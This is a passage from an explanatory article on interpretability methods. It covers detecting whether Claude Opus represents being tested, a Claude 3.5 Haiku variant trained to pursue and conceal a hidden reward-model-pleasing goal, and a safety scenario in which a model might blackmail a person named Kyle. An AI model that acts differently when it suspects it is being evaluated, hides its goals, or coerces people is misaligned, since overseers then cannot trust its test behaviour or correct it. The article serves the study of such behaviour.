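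| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 tests, though several differences were within noise |

The researchers obtained the vector in the second row by comparing activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested with activations for a similar prompt that did not. In one rewrite, a formal four-option chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was.

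Together, the manipulations are good evidence that the descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference may not be a belief. A state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also be stronger in tests and weaker after a realistic rewrite. The steering experiment shows that the NLA can detect a vector built from statements about testing, but not that the same state arises without steering in the blackmail scenario.

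To separate the two readings, researchers would need prompts such as an oddly formatted request from a real user, or a natural-looking conversation with a subtle clue that it is a test. The state should respond to the first if it represents formatting, and to the second if it represents a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a step in this direction by including real conversations flagged for harmful content, which can resemble safety tests.

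Asking Opus afterwards whether the conversation was a test wouldn't reveal the belief directly either. Opus could work out an answer from the complete transcript that it had not reached while responding, or it could answer dishonestly. Every measurement produces another output that someone has to interpret. The paper therefore claims only that its measure rises and falls with the belief, not that flagging 20% of transcripts means there is a 20% chance that Opus holds the belief. Anthropic is less careful in its announcement, which refers to what Claude "thinks but doesn't say".

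### A hidden goal that the researchers planted

When researchers train a hidden goal into a model, they can check explanations of its behaviour against that goal. One version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained to do whatever it expected reward models (the models that score answers during training) to favour, and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training documents claimed that reward models favoured chocolate. Without seeing the training data, AI agents equipped with an NLA identified the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

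Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained in the same way and found components that represent these biases of reward models. When they suppressed these components, the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. This is much stronger evidence of a link between the hidden goal and the behaviour than a description could provide. The agents' low success rate shows that finding such a goal is hard even when one exists. Šekrst and Geld add that a production model has no planted answer to check against.

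### From an effect to a belief

The experiments support four kinds of claim, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token had an effect | Change or remove it and run the model again | Without the reward formula, Opus gives odd numbers | How the token led to the answer |
| Information was present | Read it from an activation, and check inputs where it differs | Classifiers detect that a hint is at work | Whether the model used it |
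| An inner state had an effect | Change only that state and observe the output | Texas becomes California, and Austin becomes Sacramento | Whether the name we give the state is accurate |
| The model held a belief | Show that the state responds to many kinds of evidence and affects many choices as the belief would | None of the three Opus cases | Whether this is enough to call it a belief |

The first two claims don't imply each other for any particular token or activation. A model can represent a hint and ignore it, and a hint that affects the output may leave no trace in the one activation that someone examines. A single successful edit is not enough to establish the last claim. If Opus believed that it was being tested, two very different cues, an email address ending in "example.com" and a suspiciously convenient secret about Kyle, should both strengthen the same internal state. Strengthening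 that state should also change how Opus acts in coding tasks as well as in the blackmail scenario.

Safety testers may not need to go that far. If weakening the state made Opus more likely to blackmail Kyle, its good behaviour in the original test would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This would be true even if the state represented only the artificial style of the prompt.
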